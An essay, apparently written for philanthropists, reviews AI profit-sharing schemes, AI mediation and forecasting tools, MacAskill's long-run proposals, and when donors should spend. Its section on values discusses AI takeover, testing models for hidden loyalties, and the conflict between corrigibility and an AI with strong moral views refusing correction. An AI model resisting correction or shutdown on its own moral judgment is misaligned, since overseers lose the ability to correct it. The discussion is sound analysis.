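The best-known scheme for sharing AI's profits is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Because such profits are unlikely, the promise costs the company little when it signs. But if it ever earns them, it will have a strong reason to get out of the promise. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its non-profit. In 2025 it removed the limit and instead gave the non-profit a stake of about a quarter of the company.

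Most of the offers made in 2026 involve shares, which a company can hand over before it is enormously profitable. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add 2% for every 50% by which Anthropic's value rises above a baseline. If each 50% is measured from the previous increase, a tenfold rise includes five increases, and the stake could reach 15%. If each is measured from the baseline, a tenfold rise includes 18, and the stake could reach 41%.

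The fund might support charities or pay "specific populations" directly. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the fund has drawn doubts because Anthropic will own it, it need not spend a minimum each year, and it can disclose less than a foundation would. Accounting professor Brian Mittendorf described the announcement as more an intention to act later than an act now.

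In April, OpenAI proposed that America create a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and pay the returns to citizens. The company later offered to donate 1 to 5% of its shares, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The Trump administration had a similar idea, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for it. More recently, Trump said "I might" when asked whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Elon Musk has promised one SpaceX share to every American child. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) values this at $10.7 billion, or about $146 for each of 73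 million children.

These sums are large in total but small for each person. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $1 trillion a year, several times what any company earns now, and gives away a fixed share. The table shows how much each person would receive if the money were split equally among 340 million Americans, all 8.2 billion people, or the roughly 800 million who live on less than $3 a day.

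| Share of profit | Total | Each American | Each person worldwide | Each of the poorest 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 billion | $147 | $6 | $63 |
| 20% | $200 billion | $588 | $24 | $250 |
| 50% | $500 billion | $1,471 | $61 | $625 |

Even half of this profit would not support an American who had lost her job to AI, but $250 would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day ($1,095 a year) by 23%. A windfall clause might pay nothing in this case if it applied only to profits above 1% of world output. World output is about $120 trillion, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion, more than the company earns.

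A gift of shares also provides less income than it seems to. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion earlier this year, so a 5% stake is worth about $50 billion, enough for a one-time payment of $147 to each American. If the fund kept the shares and spent a 4% annual return, each American would get about $6 a year.

There is good evidence that regular payments can work. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil revenue, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend left total employment unchanged, though more people worked part-time. In rural Kenya, one-off gifts of about $1,000 from the charity GiveDirectly raised spending even among neighbours who had received nothing. But in 2016 Alaska's governor halved the dividend to help balance the budget. Payments to people in other countries would have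 much weaker protection from such cuts, because the recipients couldn't vote in the country that paid them.

Neither Musk's shares nor a public wealth fund run for American citizens would give the world's poor anything. Anthropic's fund could, and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, said in May that everyone around the world should share in the prosperity AI creates. Philanthropists who care about global poverty could usefully press Anthropic to put that principle in the fund's rules while it is still writing them.

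A national dividend could also make AI harder to slow down, because voters would lose money if AI companies' profits fell. Sharing between countries is more likely to reduce the danger, since a rival that expects a share of the gains has less reason to race, though it would have to believe the promise. MacAskill argues in *How to make the future better* that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The expected share is the same, so this is true only if gains matter less the more one already has. That is probably true of wealth, but perhaps not of military power.

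### AI tools for better decisions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological change into a decade. Governments would have to make decisions about new weapons, the rights of AI systems and much else within a few years. *How to make the future better* suggests using AI to help them decide, with tools for fact-checking, forecasting, diplomacy and advising politicians.

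In a negotiation, both sides usually hide the worst deal they would accept. Suppose a seller would accept $60 for something a buyer would pay $80 for. If the seller demands $85 and the buyer offers $55, they may give up, although any price between $60 and $80 would benefit both. An AI mediator that both trusted could learn their limits in confidence and propose $70. Countries could use the same method to settle a border dispute or agree limits on weapons, if they trusted the mediator not to leak what they told it or favour one side.

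Trials of such tools are still early. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. The mediator read each person's opinion and drafted a statement the group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. These results are encouraging, but 56% is a modest lead, and people who endorse a statement in an experiment don't have to give anything up.

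Companies will build forecasting tools for investors without any help. MacAskill expects governments to be slower to adopt them, because of privacy and procurement rules and officials' lack of time. Donors could pay for versions that governments can use, or set up an independent agency to rate how well AI models help people form accurate beliefs. A rating agency would be cheap compared with a laboratory, and safety testers already have some of the skills it would need. The Future of Life Foundation ran a fellowship in 2025 for people building tools to improve reasoning and cooperation.

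However, better advice may not change decisions. Researchers have known for decades that some voting systems represent people's preferences much better than electing whoever gets the most votes. MacAskill notes that hardly any major institution has adopted the systems they recommend, because changing systems would take power away from somebody. AI can provide more good advice, but politicians who ignore experts now may keep ignoring them. The same skills can also do harm, since a system that can find wording both sides will accept may be able to persuade either side to agree to a bad deal.

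### Steering the long run

MacAskill's proposals for the long run begin with preventing anyone from using AI to seize power. Companies could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Independent testers could check models for hidden loyalties, security rules could restrict what even senior executives do with the most capable models, and armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers. Much of this is close to ordinary safety work. For example, testing a model for secret loyalty to its developer's chief executive requires many of the same methods as testing it for dangerous aims of its own.

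One of MacAskill's models implies a reason to concentrate power. If the value of the future is the product of several factors, its average is higher when those factors rise and fall together. A single ruler might get everything right or everything wrong, which on this model is better than many decision-makers who each get something wrong. MacAskill acknowledges this implication but argues against acting on it, because people who seek power for good ends provoke resistance, may be mistaken about who is responsible enough to hold it, and may behave worse than they expect. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, which a cruel ruler could create.

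MacAskill recommends temporary agreements when nobody knows what the right rules are. His example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. After five years they began negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. Those countries expected better terms later, and they got them when the United States, which began with a majority of the votes, accepted a limit of 40%.

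Several countries could start a joint AI project in the same way. But the United States needed its partners in the 1970s because they bought Intelsat's services and ran ground stations on their own territory. A country with superintelligence might not need its partners when it renegotiated. They would need another source of bargaining power, and MacAskill suggests that America's allies build more of their own data centres and advanced chip factories. Nine years may also be far too long if AI advances quickly, so he suggests that an agreement could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of on a fixed date.

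Space is another area where temporary rules might help. The sun gives out more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a company or country that captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without using force. MacAskill expects that, unless governments act, whoever takes resources in space first will keep them. New space treaties could include a clause that forbids journeys beyond the solar system without international agreement. He thinks it might meet little opposition, presumably because few governments expect the question to arise soon. But if governments accept the clause because they think it irrelevant, they may not follow it once it matters.

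MacAskill also wants people to start discussing what AI systems would be owed if they were conscious, including whether they should own property or vote. Paying AI systems and treating them well would give them less reason to try to take over, and the added labour costs for companies would slow the intelligence explosion. But giving AI systems too many rights too early could make them harder to control, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether they are conscious.

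Developers will decide what values their systems have. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down. MacAskill thinks good values matter too. A system with a good character might push back if a president asked it to do something selfish or foolish. If it did take over, it might at least leave people the Earth. The two aims can conflict, because a system with strong moral views may refuse a correction that conflicts with them.

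*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), written partly by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, applies a similar idea to the AI systems people use now. It calls on developers to build AI that remains safe but also supports human and ecological flourishing, in ways that suit different cultures and that users choose for themselves. It compares alignment research today to psychology before the field began to study wellbeing. Just as a psychologist who can treat depression doesn't necessarily know what makes a life good, a model that refuses every dangerous request may still flatter its users or waste their time.

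They would pursue this aim at every stage, from choosing training texts to testing the trained system. They worry about paternalism, so they want users to decide which goals a system helps them with. For example, a student might ask for a system that coaches her in French and won't simply translate her homework. They would regard this as guidance she has agreed to. They offer these ideas as a research agenda and don't claim to have a full solution.

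Some evidence from schools supports these proposals, since pupils learned more from chatbots whose instructions protected learning. But many pupils in Tennessee hardly used a tutor that wouldn't give them the answers. Companies also have a commercial reason to flatter users, and developers learn within seconds what users like but may need years to learn what did them good. This research could therefore be a better use of donors' money than the companies' interest in it suggests.

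### Whether to save the money for AI labour

Donors also have to decide when to spend. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast with MacAskill and Mia Taylor, discusses spending philanthropic money on AI labour during the intelligence explosion. MacAskill had argued a year earlier that donors who will pay human researchers now should also be willing to pay for AI researchers later, when they are better and much cheaper and the most important decisions are close.

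Suppose a donor has $1 million, enough to fund a researcher for five years at $200,000 a year. If she invests it at 10% a year for three years, she will have $1.33 million. If AI can then do a year of the same work for $20,000, she can buy about 67 years of it, 13 times as much. With these invented numbers, waiting is better if the work has more than about a 1 in 13 chance of still coming in time.

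But everyone else will have cheap AI labour too. On the logarithmic model of neglectedness, the value of a donor's contribution depends on its size relative to what others do. Adding five years of work to a field that does 100 increases the total by 5%, while adding 67 years to a field that by then does 10,000 increases it by only 0.7%, so spending now is about seven times as good. The case for saving is strongest for research that nobody else will pay AI to do, which MacAskill thinks may include research on humanity's long-run strategy.

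Buying more AI labour does little to shorten drug trials. Officials also need time to learn which tools to trust, and a treaty may come too late if one country has already pulled far ahead. A child who dies of malaria this year can't benefit from better philanthropy in 2030. Saving also carries a financial risk, because many of the largest donors hold much of their wealth in AI companies' shares. When AI labour is most valuable, a company may prefer to keep all of its computers for its own use.

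A donor who wants to wait could reduce that last risk by negotiating access to models and computers now. She could also hand the decisions to someone else in advance, as the podcast suggests wealthy donors consider. This would help if the best opportunities last only a few weeks. The case for spending early is much stronger for agreements about power and space, since their purpose is to shape decisions before anyone can lock them in.

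### Where safety and benefit point in different directions

Some proposals for faster science would also speed up dangerous work. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that they had taken an AI drug-design system that normally avoided toxic molecules and set it to favor them instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX, none of which the researchers synthesized. IFP accepts that AI that speeds up medical research could also help people engineer biological weapons. But as Fist, Burga and Hwang write in *Preparing for Launch*, "we shouldn't neglect the costs of stalled progress". Donors can account for both concerns by choosing projects carefully, since some add far more danger than others.

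| Proposal | Main benefit | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Faster drug approval and delivery of existing cures | Patients get treatment sooner | Small |
| Detecting new pathogens and securing shared software | Less disease and less cybercrime | Lowers it |
| Open biological data and automated laboratories | More discoveries | Could raise or lower it |
| A national dividend or wealth fund | Income for citizens | Could raise it by making a slowdown unpopular |
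| A share of the gains for rival countries | Wealth spreads further | Lowers it if rivals trust the promise |
| AI tools for forecasting and negotiation | Better collective decisions | Probably lowers it, unless people use them to manipulate |
| Rights for AI systems | Protection for beings that may be conscious | Could raise or lower it |

Defenders of the present focus can fairly say that some of these proposals already count as risk reduction. Pathogen detection is part of biosecurity, and preventing an AI-assisted coup counts, on a broad definition, as preventing an existential catastrophe. Funding these projects does little to answer the complaint that effective altruists neglect medicine and shared wealth. Faster trials, delivery of existing cures and payments to poor people answer it more directly, because they would be worth doing even if AI posed no danger.

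Governments may be better placed to do much of that work. Exame's *Altman, Zuckerberg e Bezos* (2026), which summarises a report in Nature, cites the political scientist Rob Reich's warning that philanthropists don't answer to the public as government agencies do. Philanthropists may pay for research that interests them rather than research most patients need. Only a government can change the rules for approving drugs, and few donors could pay for a programme as large as Egypt's. But governments are often slow to try something new. A foundation can pay for a trial, publish the result, good or bad, and leave a government to pay for treating millions of people.

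The hardest conflict is over who should build superintelligence. A single project, run by one country or several, could end the race between companies and spend more time on safety. It would also create an organisation that might end up governing the world. MacAskill thinks such plans look worse to someone who cares about how good the future is as well as whether people survive. Someone who thinks AI takeover is much more likely than dictatorship could accept all his reasons and still want a single project.
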